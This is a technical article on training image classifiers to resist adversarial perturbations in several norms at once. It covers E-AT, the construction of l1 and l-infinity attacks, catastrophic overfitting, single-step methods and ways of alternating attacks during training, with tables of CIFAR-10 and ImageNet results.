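$$\sum_{p\in\{1,\infty\}}\lambda_p\left[\frac1{k_B}\sum_{i=1}^{k_B}\max\Big(0,1-\frac{d^B_{p,i}}{\gamma_p}\Big)+\frac1{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\max\Big(0,1-\frac{d^D_{p,i}}{\gamma_p}\Big)\right]$$

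Here d^B is the lp distance to the i-th closest face, d^D is the lp distance to the i-th closest decision boundary, and K is the number of labels. Each penalty is zero once the distance reaches γp, and the best values of γp were one to two times the radius used for testing. The weights λ1 and λ∞ balance the two norms. For a misclassified image d^D is negative, which makes the penalty larger and pushes the network towards the correct label.

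The number of faces in the sum, k_B, starts at 20% of the hidden units and falls to 5% during training. The theorem depends only on the nearest face, but pushing many faces away at once widens the region faster and also affects neighboring regions.

Croce and Hein got their certified results from two existing verification methods, not from Theorem 4.1 itself. These methods can also certify a ball that extends beyond one region, but they work well only when few units can switch inside the ball, which the regulariser encourages. The table gives error rates in per cent, with the union taken over all three norms. The true union error lies between the values in the last two columns.

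| Dataset and training | Error without attack | Union error found by attacks | Certified upper bound on union error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.9 | 88.5 | 100 |
| MNIST, adversarial in three norms | 0.8 | 4.9 | 100 |
| MNIST, MMR-Universal | 3.0 | 12.4 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 23.3 | 88.6 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial in three norms | 35.4 | 57.1 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal | 47.0 | 63.8 | 64.6 |

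The certified union accuracy is therefore 79.2% on MNIST and 35.4% on CIFAR-10. The best of the ten rival training methods had an upper bound on union error of 99.9% on MNIST and 98.0% on CIFAR-10. On two other datasets, the rivals' best bounds were somewhat lower but still far above MMR-Universal's, at 86.8% against 52.9% on pictures of clothing and 80.9% against 52.4% on traffic signs.

The regulariser has no l2 term, yet it produced l2 guarantees. On CIFAR-10 the certified l2 error was at most 53.6%, compared with 56.3% for an older version of the regulariser that targeted l2. On MNIST the figures were 10.4% and 14.3%. A different method trained for l2 did better than both, with 49.3% on CIFAR-10 and 6.6% on MNIST, but it gave no l1 guarantees.

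These guarantees don't extend to the settings where people use E-AT. The CIFAR-10 radii were four to six times smaller than the standard ones. The networks had two convolutional layers and another hidden layer of 100 units, and a larger architecture didn't significantly improve the results. The CIFAR-10 model also misclassified almost half the unperturbed images. Although nobody could prove it, the model trained adversarially in three norms may well be the more robust of the two, since attacks succeeded on fewer images.

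Certification in several norms has remained hard. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, covers only l-infinity. It cites l2 certification work on models with just 192 hidden units, while its own network has over ten million parameters. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) introduces CURE, a training framework that aims directly at certified accuracy on a union of norms.

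### Three tests on adversarially trained networks

The 2022 study contains three tests of the hull argument on a ResNet-18 at or near the standard CIFAR-10 radii.

In the first experiment, Croce and Hein varied the l-infinity and l1 radii while keeping their product fixed. They took a network already trained on l-infinity attacks and fine-tuned copies of it with E-AT for three passes through the training set, using pairs from (16/255, 6) to (4/255, 24). For these pairs, the hull's l2 radius stays at about 0.61, while the union's rises from 0.12 to 0.43 (they report 0.13 and 0.44). They then used FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and plotted robust accuracy against the l2 radius. The curves were similar for all pairs, with small drops that they attribute to lower accuracy on unperturbed images.

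The union radius is only a guaranteed minimum, so a network can exceed it without contradicting the linear argument. The more informative result is that l2 robustness hardly changed while the union radius grew by a factor of 3.5. However, all the copies started from the same network, which already had 59.8% robust accuracy in l2 at radius 0.5. Fine-tuning at the standard radii raised this by only about eight points, to 68.1%, which left little room for the pairs of radii to differ. Part of the similarity may therefore come from the shared starting point. Training a network from random weights for each pair would be a cleaner test.

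The second test did use networks trained from random weights. The E-AT model's l2 curve was close to those of a model trained on l2 attacks and of methods that include l2 attacks in training. The table shows the results at l2 radius 0.5, in per cent. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Training | Correct without attack | Correct under l2 attack | Share of correct images that survive |
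|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 84.0 | 59.7 | 71 |
| l1 only | 85.9 | 64.9 | 76 |
| l2 only | 88.9 | 68.7 | 77 |
| MAX (worst of three attacks) | 80.4 | 66.0 | 82 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 66.4 | 81 |

E-AT scores 2.3 points below the l2 model, and its lower accuracy on unperturbed images more than accounts for the gap. This is encouraging for anyone considering leaving out the l2 attack.

The networks' l2 robustness is weaker evidence for the explanation. The model trained only on l1 attacks reaches 64.9% accuracy under l2 attacks, although the l1 ball alone guarantees an l2 radius of just 0.217. The convex hull of the l1 and l-infinity balls can't explain this, because the model withstands l-infinity attacks on only 22.1% of images. l1 training alone evidently provides much of the l2 robustness, and adding l-infinity attacks raises the share of surviving images from 76% to 81%. These networks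 also used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, so they have no linear regions and Theorem 4.1 doesn't apply to them.

The third test covered two training methods that can choose an l2 attack. MAX trains on whichever of the l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks produces the highest loss, and MSD picks the best norm at each step of the attack. Croce and Hein counted these choices in every pass through the training data. Both methods chose l-infinity most often, l1 three to four times less often, and l2 almost never.

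This is close to what the linear theory predicts. At the standard radii, an l2 attack changes a linear classifier's score by at most 81% as much as the stronger of the l1 and l-infinity attacks, so it should never be the strongest of the three. The network could be fairly nonlinear before the l2 attack was regularly the strongest. A similar count on ImageNet, where the hull only just covers the l2 ball, would be a harder test.

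I find the third test the most convincing because it shows directly that the l2 attack would have added almost nothing to training. The test depends on the l2 attack being reasonably strong, since a weak one would also rarely beat the other attacks.

### Flat boundaries without a linear response

Adversarially trained networks are probably not linear across the balls. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) compares the change in a network's output with the change a linear approximation predicts. The two diverge at a perturbation size of only 0.20 to 0.23 brightness levels, with or without adversarial training. An l-infinity attack at the standard radius changes pixel values by up to eight levels, roughly forty times as much.

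Beyond that point, the median ratio of the actual to the predicted change peaks at 2.6 without adversarial training and at 658 with the largest training budget. Adversarial training shrinks the predicted change, so the ratio can be very large even when the output changes little. Still, the result rules out the simplest explanation of E-AT's success, that training makes the linear approximation accurate over the whole attack range.

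The hull argument can hold even when the classifier's score is non-linear, because it needs only a convex region of correctly classified images. For example, cubing a linear classifier's score makes it respond very non-linearly to perturbations but leaves the flat decision boundary unchanged. The shape of the boundary therefore matters more than the accuracy of the linear approximation.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared the decision boundaries of two ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, one trained ordinarily and one trained on l2 attacks of radius 0.5. For each of 50 test images, they found nearby points on the boundary and calculated how strongly it bends in every direction. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The training method affected how much the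 boundary bent far more than the architecture did.

A flatter boundary is not necessarily convex, however. At every boundary point that Paiton and colleagues examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Where it bends towards the image, it forms the kind of dent that can break the hull argument. The bending was also stronger in the directions that attacks find than in random ones. Paiton and colleagues measured it only at individual points, so we can't tell from their results whether any dent reaches deep enough between the l1 and l-infinity balls to matter. They also used a smooth activation function and trained only in l2, so a ReLU network trained with E-AT may have a different boundary.

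For ReLU networks, *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites experiments in which robustness rose as the number of linear regions near the data fell. This favours the hull argument. But in the same line of work, the remaining boundaries between linear regions gathered around the decision boundaries, which a successful attack must cross.

### Attacks that mix the two norms

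An l2 attack searches only part of the hull. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proposed an attack that can search all of it, which they call an affine attack. The attacker picks a fraction β between 0 and 1 and adds two perturbations, one within β times the l-infinity radius and the other within 1 − β times the l1 radius. The possible sums are exactly the points of the hull, since every point of the hull is a weighted average of a point from each ball.

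A linear classifier provably has the same error on the convex hull of the l1 and l-infinity balls as on their union, so an attacker gains nothing by mixing the two kinds of perturbation. The proof extends to models that are linear around each data point.

For non-linear models, the gap can be large. Tramèr and Boneh proved this on a version of the toy dataset from the first section, which has one strong feature and at least 200 weak ones, each shifted towards the label by η. If the attacker has an l-infinity radius of 1.5η and an l1 radius of 3, some non-linear classifier has an error of at most 35% on the union of the two balls, but every classifier has an error of at least 50% on the hull.

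The proof uses a single attack that combines an l-infinity perturbation at two thirds of its allowed radius with an l1 perturbation at one third of its allowed radius. The l-infinity part has size η and cancels the shift in every weak feature. The l1 part has size 1 and sets the strong feature to zero. Nothing in the input then depends on the label, so no classifier can beat guessing. Neither attack can do this alone, because the l-infinity attack is too small to erase the strong feature and the l1 attack can barely change the sum of the weak ones.

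On CIFAR-10 the effect was much smaller. Tramèr and Boneh's model from the first section withstood both attacks, applied separately, on 61.1% of images. When they attacked it by updating the two perturbations in turn, its accuracy fell to 58.0%. Mixing l-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%, and the theory predicts that this combination gives the attacker a real gain.

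They concluded that mixing l1 and l-infinity perturbations is no stronger than choosing between them. That conclusion is slightly generous, given a drop of 3.1 points, or about 31 of the 1,000 test images. Some of those images may be vulnerable only to perturbations between the balls. Others may have been vulnerable inside one of the balls, but the separate attacks missed the perturbation. Telling these cases apart would require searching each ball again with stronger attacks.

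They left the l1 and l-infinity mixture out of their MNIST tests because gradient attacks were unreliable there. Their l-infinity model, trained at radius 0.3, behaved simply on the l-infinity ball but not on the l1 ball. It had learned first-layer units that switch on only when a pixel value passes a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black or white, so an l-infinity attack hardly ever switches these units. An l1 or l2 attack can push a few pixels past the threshold, but a black pixel gets no gradient through a unit that is off, so a gradient attack can't identify which pixels to push. The model kept 78.1% accuracy under l2 PGD but only 11.3% once they added other attacks, including one that uses no gradients.

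High l2 robustness measured only with a gradient attack is weak evidence that the convex hull argument holds. The MNIST radii would also have failed the covered-radius check, because an l1 radius of 10 and an l-infinity radius of 0.3 cover an l2 radius of only 1.74, while the l2 threat model used a radius of 2.

### Covering the l2 ball and covering the whole hull

E-AT only needs the classifier to withstand perturbations in the l2 ball of radius 0.5, which is far smaller than the convex hull of the l1 and l-infinity balls. Suppose an attacker uses half of each CIFAR-10 budget, raising four black pixels halfway to white and shifting every value in the picture by four brightness levels. The combined perturbation lies in the hull, but its l2 norm is about 2, four times the l2 radius. Its l1 norm is about 54 and its l-infinity norm about 0.52, so it is also far outside the other two balls, and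 none of the three tests from 2022 covers it.

This doesn't matter to someone defending against the union of the three balls. The l2 curves and the selection counts support leaving the l2 attack out of training at the standard CIFAR-10 radii, as long as the finished model is still tested against l2 attacks.

If an attacker could plausibly combine faint noise over the whole picture with a few strongly altered pixels, the model also needs a test against mixed attacks. The 2019 result of 58.0% can't replace that test, because it came from one network at smaller radii, trained on the worse of two attacks rather than with E-AT. The test should cover several values of β, since an even split of the budgets may not be the most damaging. In the toy dataset, the split that defeats every classifier is two thirds to one third.

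## Building the l1 and l-infinity attacks used in training

E-AT's l1 and l-infinity attacks are both versions of PGD, with different steps and projections. The l-infinity version needs only a few lines of code. The l1 version is easy to get wrong, and a model trained on a weak l1 attack can look robust in l1 when it isn't.

### The l-infinity attack

PGD chooses each step as if the loss were linear around the current image. In l-infinity, only the sign of each gradient entry then matters, as with the weights of a linear classifier. The attack repeats four operations:

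1. Compute the gradient g at the current perturbed image.
2. Add the step size times sign(g).
3. Clip each value to within e-infinity of its original.
4. Clip each value to the range from 0 to 1.

In 2022, Croce and Hein ran PGD for rival training methods with a step size of a quarter of the radius, or two brightness levels on CIFAR-10. Eight of the ten steps can then move a pixel value across the whole ball, from eight levels below its original to eight above. For E-AT, they used APGD, which adjusts the step size during the attack.

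For l-infinity, the two clipping operations together give the exact projection because each limits every pixel value separately. A value that starts at 0.98 has to stay between 0.949 and 1, regardless of the other values. In l1, the limit applies to the sum of all the changes, so one value's limit affects how much the others can change.

### Why the l1 step has to change many values

In l1, the same linear approximation puts the whole step on the single value with the largest absolute gradient, so ten steps change at most ten values. Since no pixel value can move by more than 1, the ten steps use at most 10 of the 12 units in the CIFAR-10 budget. They usually use far less, because a mid-grey value can move by only 0.5.

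In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh designed the SLIDE (sparse l1 descent) attack to fix this. It keeps only the largest gradient entries, replaces them with their signs and scales the result to the chosen l1 step size. It also skips any value already at 0 or 1 that the step would push out of range. SLIDE usually keeps 1% of the entries, so each step on CIFAR-10 changes 31 values. In 2021, Croce and Hein ran it at radius 12 with a step size of 3.06, which moves each of the 31 values by about 0.1. The smoothed l1 step in MSD also uses the k largest gradient entries.

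The pixel range partly justifies these denser steps. Croce and Hein derived the best step for a linear loss when the image's values must also stay between 0 and 1. The attacker pushes the value with the largest absolute gradient to the end of its range, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. For random images and gradients at radius 12, this changes about 25 values on average.

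### Projecting onto the ball and the pixel range together

A step often raises the perturbation's l1 norm above e1. Projecting onto the l1 ball, ignoring the pixel range, reduces every absolute change by the same amount λ and sets any change smaller than λ to zero. The remaining absolute changes must add up to e1, which determines λ. Earlier l1 attacks, including SLIDE, used this projection and then clipped the image to the pixel range.

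Projecting onto the l1 ball and then clipping gives an allowed image, but usually not the nearest one. The projection can use part of the l1 budget to push a pixel past white or black, and clipping removes that part without making it available to other pixels.

The exact projection handles both limits at once. Let v_i be the absolute change to value i after the step, and let r_i be its room, meaning the distance from the original value to the end of the range in the direction of the change. The new absolute change is

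$$c_i=\max\big(0,\;\min(v_i-\lambda,\;r_i)\big)$$

If capping every change at its room already brings the total down to e1 or less, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is the number that makes the c_i add up to e1. Sorting the values v_i and v_i − r_i is enough to find λ, so the running time grows as d log d, as it does for a standard l1 projection. In 2021, Croce and Hein's new attack with the exact projection took about 27 seconds to run 100 steps on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, slightly longer than SLIDE, which took about 25 seconds.

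Croce and Hein proved that projecting and then clipping never gives a larger l1 perturbation than the exact projection, and under mild conditions gives a strictly smaller one. In their simulations, the difference was largest for steps that changed fewer than 50 values, as SLIDE's do. For those steps, projecting and then clipping gave points far inside the l1 ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. An attack that projects and then clips therefore has trouble reaching part of the threat model.

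### One l1 step by hand

Suppose an image has six values and the l1 budget is 1.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 | Value 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gradient | 5 | −4 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Room | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A step of size 1.5 on the three largest gradient entries changes the first three values by +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The absolute changes total 1.5, so the attack has to project.

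The l1 projection subtracts 1/6 from each change, which leaves 0.333. The first value would then be 1.233, so clipping reduces it to 1 and its change to 0.1. The three changes now add up to 0.767, which leaves almost a quarter of the budget unused.

The exact projection caps the first change at 0.1 and leaves 0.9 for the other two. With λ = 0.05, those two change by 0.45 each, so the total is exactly 1. The perturbed image is (1, 0.15, 0.75, 0.5, 0.2, 0.8).

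The next table compares these results with those of two other steps. The predicted rise in loss is the sum of the products of each gradient entry and the change to the corresponding value.

| Step | Changes to values 1, 2 and 3 | Budget used | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest entry only, then clip | +0.1, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Three largest, l1 projection, then clip | +0.1, −0.333, +0.333 | 0.77 | 2.83 |
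| Three largest, exact projection | +0.1, −0.45, +0.45 | 1.00 | 3.65 |
| Best step for a linear loss | +0.1, −0.6, +0.3 | 1.00 | 3.80 |

The last step would be the best choice if the gradient were constant. In a neural network the gradient changes as the pixels change, so a multi-step attack can do better by trying more values first and narrowing them down later.

### l1-APGD

Croce and Hein's 2021 attack, l1-APGD, works this way. Its first steps change many values, which gives fast progress when there are only a few steps. Later steps change fewer, because the perturbations with the highest loss are probably sparse. The attack runs as follows:

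1. Start with steps that change 20% of the values when testing a model, or 5% when training one. On CIFAR-10, 5% is about 154 values. Set the step size to e1.
2. After each step, apply the exact projection and save the image if its loss is the highest so far.
3. At regular checkpoints, count how many values differ from the original in the best image so far. Make the next steps change two thirds of that number.
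4. If the number of values per step has fallen by more than 5% since the previous checkpoint, reset the step size to e1 and restart from the best image. Otherwise divide the step size by 1.5, but never let it drop below a tenth of e1.

The checkpoints come after every 4% of the planned steps, rounded up to a whole step. A ten-step attack therefore adjusts itself at every step, and a 100-step attack at every fourth. Towards the end of a long attack, each step changes roughly 20 values on average. This is close to the theoretical estimate of 25 for random images, although no rule in the algorithm requires it.

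For testing, Croce and Hein built a stronger version of l1-APGD that searches a ball of three times the allowed radius for the first 30% of its steps, twice the radius for the next 30%, and the allowed radius for the rest. With 100 steps, this version reduced an l2-trained model's accuracy to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE. They also tested SLIDE on twelve models, using five settings for the share of values it changes. The best setting differed between models, and l1-APGD beat the best of the five on eleven of the twelve models.

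### How many steps to use

Croce and Hein used these step counts for E-AT in 2022:

| Dataset | l-infinity steps | l1 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 15 |
| MNIST | 5 | 50 |

Ten steps is a common choice for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein used three times as many steps for l1 as for l-infinity, because maximising the loss is harder in an l1 ball cut off by the pixel range. Earlier groups had had trouble with MNIST and used up to 100 PGD steps on it. For this dataset, Croce and Hein raised the l1 attack to 50 steps and its initial share of changed values to 10%, and cut the l-infinity attack to five steps to save time.

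The l1 steps can take up most of the training time. One pass through ImageNet took about 6 hours with the l-infinity attack, 20 hours with the l1 attack and 13.5 hours with E-AT. The claim that E-AT takes as long as training for a single norm therefore holds only when the two attacks use similar numbers of steps, as on CIFAR-10.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a model stays robust to the attack used in training, but its robustness to stronger attacks in the same ball collapses, often to nearly zero within a few passes through the data. It is best known from training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single l-infinity step of length e-infinity.

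In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a collapsed model they had trained with fixed-size FGSM steps. When they varied the step length, accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The model had learned to classify images correctly near the distance where the training attack landed, but not at shorter distances. They call this epsilon overfitting.

In l1, even training with a ten-step attack can cause the collapse. In 2021, Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 model with ten-step SLIDE. After about 4,000 training iterations, its accuracy under 100-step l1-APGD fell to nearly zero, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. Making SLIDE change 5% of the values instead of 1% prevented the collapse, but the model's final robust accuracy was only about 50%. A model trained with ten-step l1-APGD reached 59.7% under the worst of five other attacks.

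Croce and Hein suspected that SLIDE's perturbations were too alike because they all change a similar number of values. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues concluded that updating only the values with the largest gradients at each step strongly favours sparse perturbations, and that the model can overfit to these while remaining vulnerable to denser ones. They also found l1 training more prone to catastrophic overfitting than l2 or l-infinity training.

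The problem may not appear in the training log at all. The SLIDE-trained model was also robust to SLIDE on test images, so testing on unseen images with the same attack would not have revealed the failure. One warning sign is higher accuracy under attack than on unperturbed images. A worst-case attack can never produce this, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. It does happen with FGSM, but a model can also collapse without showing this sign.

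A safer check is to run 100-step l1-APGD on a small set of held-out images at regular intervals during training. It should lower accuracy somewhat more than the ten-step attack does. If accuracy falls to nearly zero, the model has overfitted to the training attack. This matters particularly for E-AT, which chooses its next attack partly based on the l1 errors measured in training. A weak l1 attack makes those errors look small, so E-AT would train on l1 less often.

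### Cutting the attack to one step

A single-step attack costs about a tenth as much as a ten-step one. The difficulty is to avoid the collapse.

Jiang and colleagues' method, Fast-EG-l1, drops the sparse step. It moves along the full gradient, as an l2 attack would, and then projects onto an l1 ball:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\|\delta\|_1\le e_{\text{train}}}\left(\delta+\sqrt{e_1}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right),\qquad e_{\text{train}}=2e_1$$

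Here Π is the projection. For a target radius of 12, the step has an l2 length of about 3.5 and the training radius is 24. Doubling the training radius from 12 to 24 raised robust accuracy at radius 12 from 38.2% to 50.3%, probably because projecting onto a larger ball sets fewer changes to zero, so the perturbations stay denser. Tripling it instead gave 48.1%.

NuAT is an earlier single-step method that adds a smoothing term to the loss.

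| Training attack | Robust accuracy in l1, radius 12 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step APGD | 55.8% | 2.58 hours |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.3% | 0.67 hours |
| NuAT | 48.4% | 1.01 hours |
| FGSM with a random start | 36.3% | 0.76 hours |

Fast-EG-l1 gives up about five and a half points of l1 accuracy for training that is almost four times faster.

*Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models* (Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi, 2022) had already introduced NCAT, a single-step training method for several norms. Its l1 attack takes the step that would be best if the loss were linear, pushing the most influential input values to the ends of their range until the l1 budget runs out. NCAT also uses two other measures to keep training stable.

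The first is NuAT's smoothing term. For each batch, the training program forms a matrix in which each row is the change the attack causes in the network's outputs for one image. It computes the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The attack is designed to increase this norm along with the ordinary loss. Including the norm favors perturbations that change the outputs in different ways for different images. The weight update reduces the norm along with the loss on the unperturbed images.

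The second measure is to increase the attack radius gradually. For l1, the radius grows linearly from 0 to 12 and stays there for the last few passes through the data. Sriramanan and colleagues found that both measures were necessary. Single-step l1 training with a random start collapsed early, and gradually increasing the radius only delayed the collapse. Training with the smoothing term at a fixed radius also failed. With both measures, training remained stable for all 100 passes.

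NCAT covers several norms by switching between l1 and l-infinity attacks from batch to batch at a fixed frequency. Like E-AT, it does not train on l2 attacks. Sriramanan and colleagues also tried choosing the norm based on the losses on held-out images, but this needed extra tuning and depended on how well each attack had converged. The final model uses a running average of the weights, which reduces the influence of whichever norm was used last in training.

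The table compares NCAT with multi-step methods on CIFAR-10, in per cent. NCAT+ gives the smoothing term more weight.

| Network and training | Attack steps per batch | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, E-AT | 10 | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| ResNet-18, MAX | 30 | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-18, NCAT | 1 | 80.3 | 46.0 | 67.0 | 46.9 | 42.6 |
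| ResNet-18, NCAT+ | 1 | 77.5 | 46.1 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, E-AT | 10 | 79.9 | 46.6 | 66.2 | 56.0 | 46.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10, NCAT | 1 | 81.5 | 46.3 | 68.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 |

On the small network, NCAT matches E-AT's union accuracy even though its l1 accuracy is six points lower. E-AT's union accuracy is limited mainly by the l-infinity attack, against which NCAT is three points more accurate. On the larger network, NCAT loses this advantage, and its union accuracy is 1.8 points lower than E-AT's.

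Alternating the norms does not fully explain these results. Sriramanan and colleagues used the same method to train a ResNet-18 on l1 attacks only, and it was 38.0% accurate against l-infinity attacks, compared with 22.1% for a model trained on ten-step l1 attacks. The smoothing term, the gradual radius or the averaged weights must therefore provide some robustness beyond the norm used in training. Anyone who copies only the single-step attacks and the alternation should not expect the same union accuracy.

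More recent work has improved single-step training mainly in l-infinity. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, studied single-step attacks in lp norms from l2 to l-infinity. Training in l-infinity collapsed, while training in l2 was stable but gave less l-infinity robustness. They link the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixel values, and measure the effective number of values by

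$$\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

This quantity is 1 if only one gradient entry is nonzero and d if all entries have the same absolute value. When it is low, their method chooses a smaller p, which moves the attack closer to l2. Fast-EG-l1 also uses an l2 step, but in an l1 attack.

Teymourian and colleagues instead vary the step size. Their method, SORA, draws a random step size for each pixel value and lowers the upper limit when the gradient changes a lot between the starting point and the attacked image. They also propose an early warning signal, PertAlign, which is the cosine similarity between the gradients at those two points. It adds almost no computation because training already computes almost everything it needs. In one run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

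Single-step training that is stable in one norm may not be stable in another. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, limited how many values an attacker may change, but not by how much. They found that remedies developed for other norms did not properly prevent the collapse under this limit. An l-infinity remedy such as SORA therefore needs to be tested on l1 attacks before anyone relies on it for the l1 half of E-AT.

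On CIFAR-10 there is little reason to take that risk with a small network, since a pass with ten-step E-AT takes under three minutes. A single step is easier to justify on large images, where the l1 attack takes up most of the training time.

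## Alternating the two attacks during training

For each training batch, E-AT picks either l1 or l-infinity at random and attacks the batch only in that norm. Four older schemes train on all three of the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. How they combine the attacks determines how much computation they need and what kind of attacker they prepare a network for.

### The four older schemes

Let L_p(x) be the highest loss that a perturbation in the lp ball can cause on an image x:

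$$L_p(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le e_p}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Tramèr and Boneh introduced MAX and AVG in 2019. Both run a separate attack in each norm on every image. MAX then trains only on the perturbed image with the highest loss, while AVG trains on all three:

$$\text{MAX: }\;\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}L_p(x)\qquad\qquad\text{AVG: }\;\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}L_p(x)$$

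If every attack found its true maximum, MAX would train on the worst perturbation in the union. AVG trains on every perturbation it computes, which helps when the three losses are so close that picking the highest is nearly arbitrary.

MSD, short for multi steepest descent, merges the three attacks into one. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that separate attacks are short-sighted, because each ignores the room that the other balls offer. At every step, MSD computes the gradient once, builds one candidate per norm and keeps the candidate with the highest loss:

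$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_p\big(\delta^t+v_p(\delta^t)\big),\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta_p^{t+1},\,y)$$

Here v_p is the usual attack step for norm p, which for l2 is the gradient scaled to a fixed length. Π_p projects onto the lp ball, so the perturbation always lies in at least one of the three balls. But changing the norm late in the attack can remove much of the perturbation built up so far. If l-infinity steps have shifted all 3072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by eight brightness levels, projecting onto the l1 ball of radius 12 cuts most of those changes to one level or less.

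Stochastic Adversarial Training (SAT), which Madaan and colleagues proposed in 2021, is the simplest of the four. For each batch, it picks one of the three norms with equal probability and trains only on L_p for that norm.

The next table shows the compute needed for one batch with ten-step attacks. A gradient pass runs the network forwards and then backwards, while a forward pass only computes the loss.

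| Scheme | Gradient passes for the attack | Extra forward passes | Perturbed copies of each image in the weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 30 | up to 3 | 1 |
| AVG | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| MSD | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| SAT | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| E-AT | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Forward passes take less compute than gradient passes, so MSD takes about twice as long as training in one norm, and MAX and AVG take about three times as long.

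MAX and AVG can also be hard to tune. On handwritten digits, Maini and colleagues searched over many training settings, and MAX exceeded 40% union accuracy in only about a tenth of them. MSD exceeded 50% in around 40% of its runs. On CIFAR-10, they reported 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. In 2022, Croce and Hein attacked the same MSD network more strongly and measured a union accuracy of 41.4%, compared with 44.0% for their own MAX network.

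### The E-AT loop

An epoch is one pass through the training set. In each epoch, E-AT keeps a running average of the robust training error in each norm, which is the share of attacked training images that the network gets wrong. The loop runs as follows:

1. At the start of the epoch, clear both running averages.
2. For each batch, compute the probability of each norm from the current averages and draw one norm.
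3. Hold the weights fixed and attack every image in the batch in that norm, using the l1 or l-infinity version of APGD.
4. Count the attacked images that the network misclassifies, and update the running average for that norm.
5. Update the weights on the attacked images, then go on to the next batch.

The probability of drawing norm p is

$$P(p)=\frac{\text{rerr}_p}{\text{rerr}_1+\text{rerr}_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\}$$

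where rerr_p is the running error in that norm. The rule needs no extra attacks, because training produces these errors anyway. At the start of an epoch there is nothing to average yet, so the program needs a default, such as even odds until it has run both attacks once.

Take a ResNet-18 that someone has already trained on l-infinity attacks. It fails on 92.3% of images in l1 and on 51.9% in l-infinity. These are test errors, but they can stand in for the training errors here. The probability of an l1 attack is then

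$$\frac{92.3}{92.3+51.9}=0.64$$

With batches of 128, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 batches. If the errors stayed where they were, about 250 of those batches would use l1 attacks and 141 would use l-infinity attacks. In practice, the l1 error falls as soon as the network starts training on l1 attacks, and the probability of choosing each attack moves back towards one half.

The adaptive rule matters much less when training starts from random weights. A network that guesses among ten classes is wrong on about 90% of images in either norm, so the odds start out even. At the end of Croce and Hein's training from scratch, the ResNet-18 had test errors of 57.0% in l-infinity and 47.0% in l1, which would give l-infinity a probability of 0.55. The odds would reach two to one only if one error were twice the other. Croce and Hein report that simple alternation or choosing each attack with equal probability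 works well from scratch, and they designed the adaptive rule mainly for very short fine-tuning.

### What alternation approximates

*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the worst-case problem, where the attacker always picks the most damaging norm, from the average problem, where the attacker picks a norm at random. MAX and MSD address the worst-case problem. AVG and SAT address the average problem, AVG by computing all three losses and SAT by sampling one of them.

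Drawing l1 or l-infinity with even odds is also a way of solving an average problem, in this case with two norms. The expected loss on an image is half the sum of L_1 and L_∞. Neither loss can be negative, so

$$\max(L_1,L_\infty)\;\le\;L_1+L_\infty\;\le\;2\max(L_1,L_\infty)$$

Training that makes the sum small therefore also makes the worst case small. But the sum and the maximum can rank two networks differently. Suppose one network has robust errors of 50% in both norms and another has 20% in one norm and 75% in the other. The second has the smaller sum, 95% against 100%, but an attacker who can choose the norm defeats it far more often.

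E-AT's adaptive odds correct for this to some extent. The expected weight update follows the direction

$$\frac{\text{rerr}_1\nabla L_1+\text{rerr}_\infty\nabla L_\infty}{\text{rerr}_1+\text{rerr}_\infty}$$

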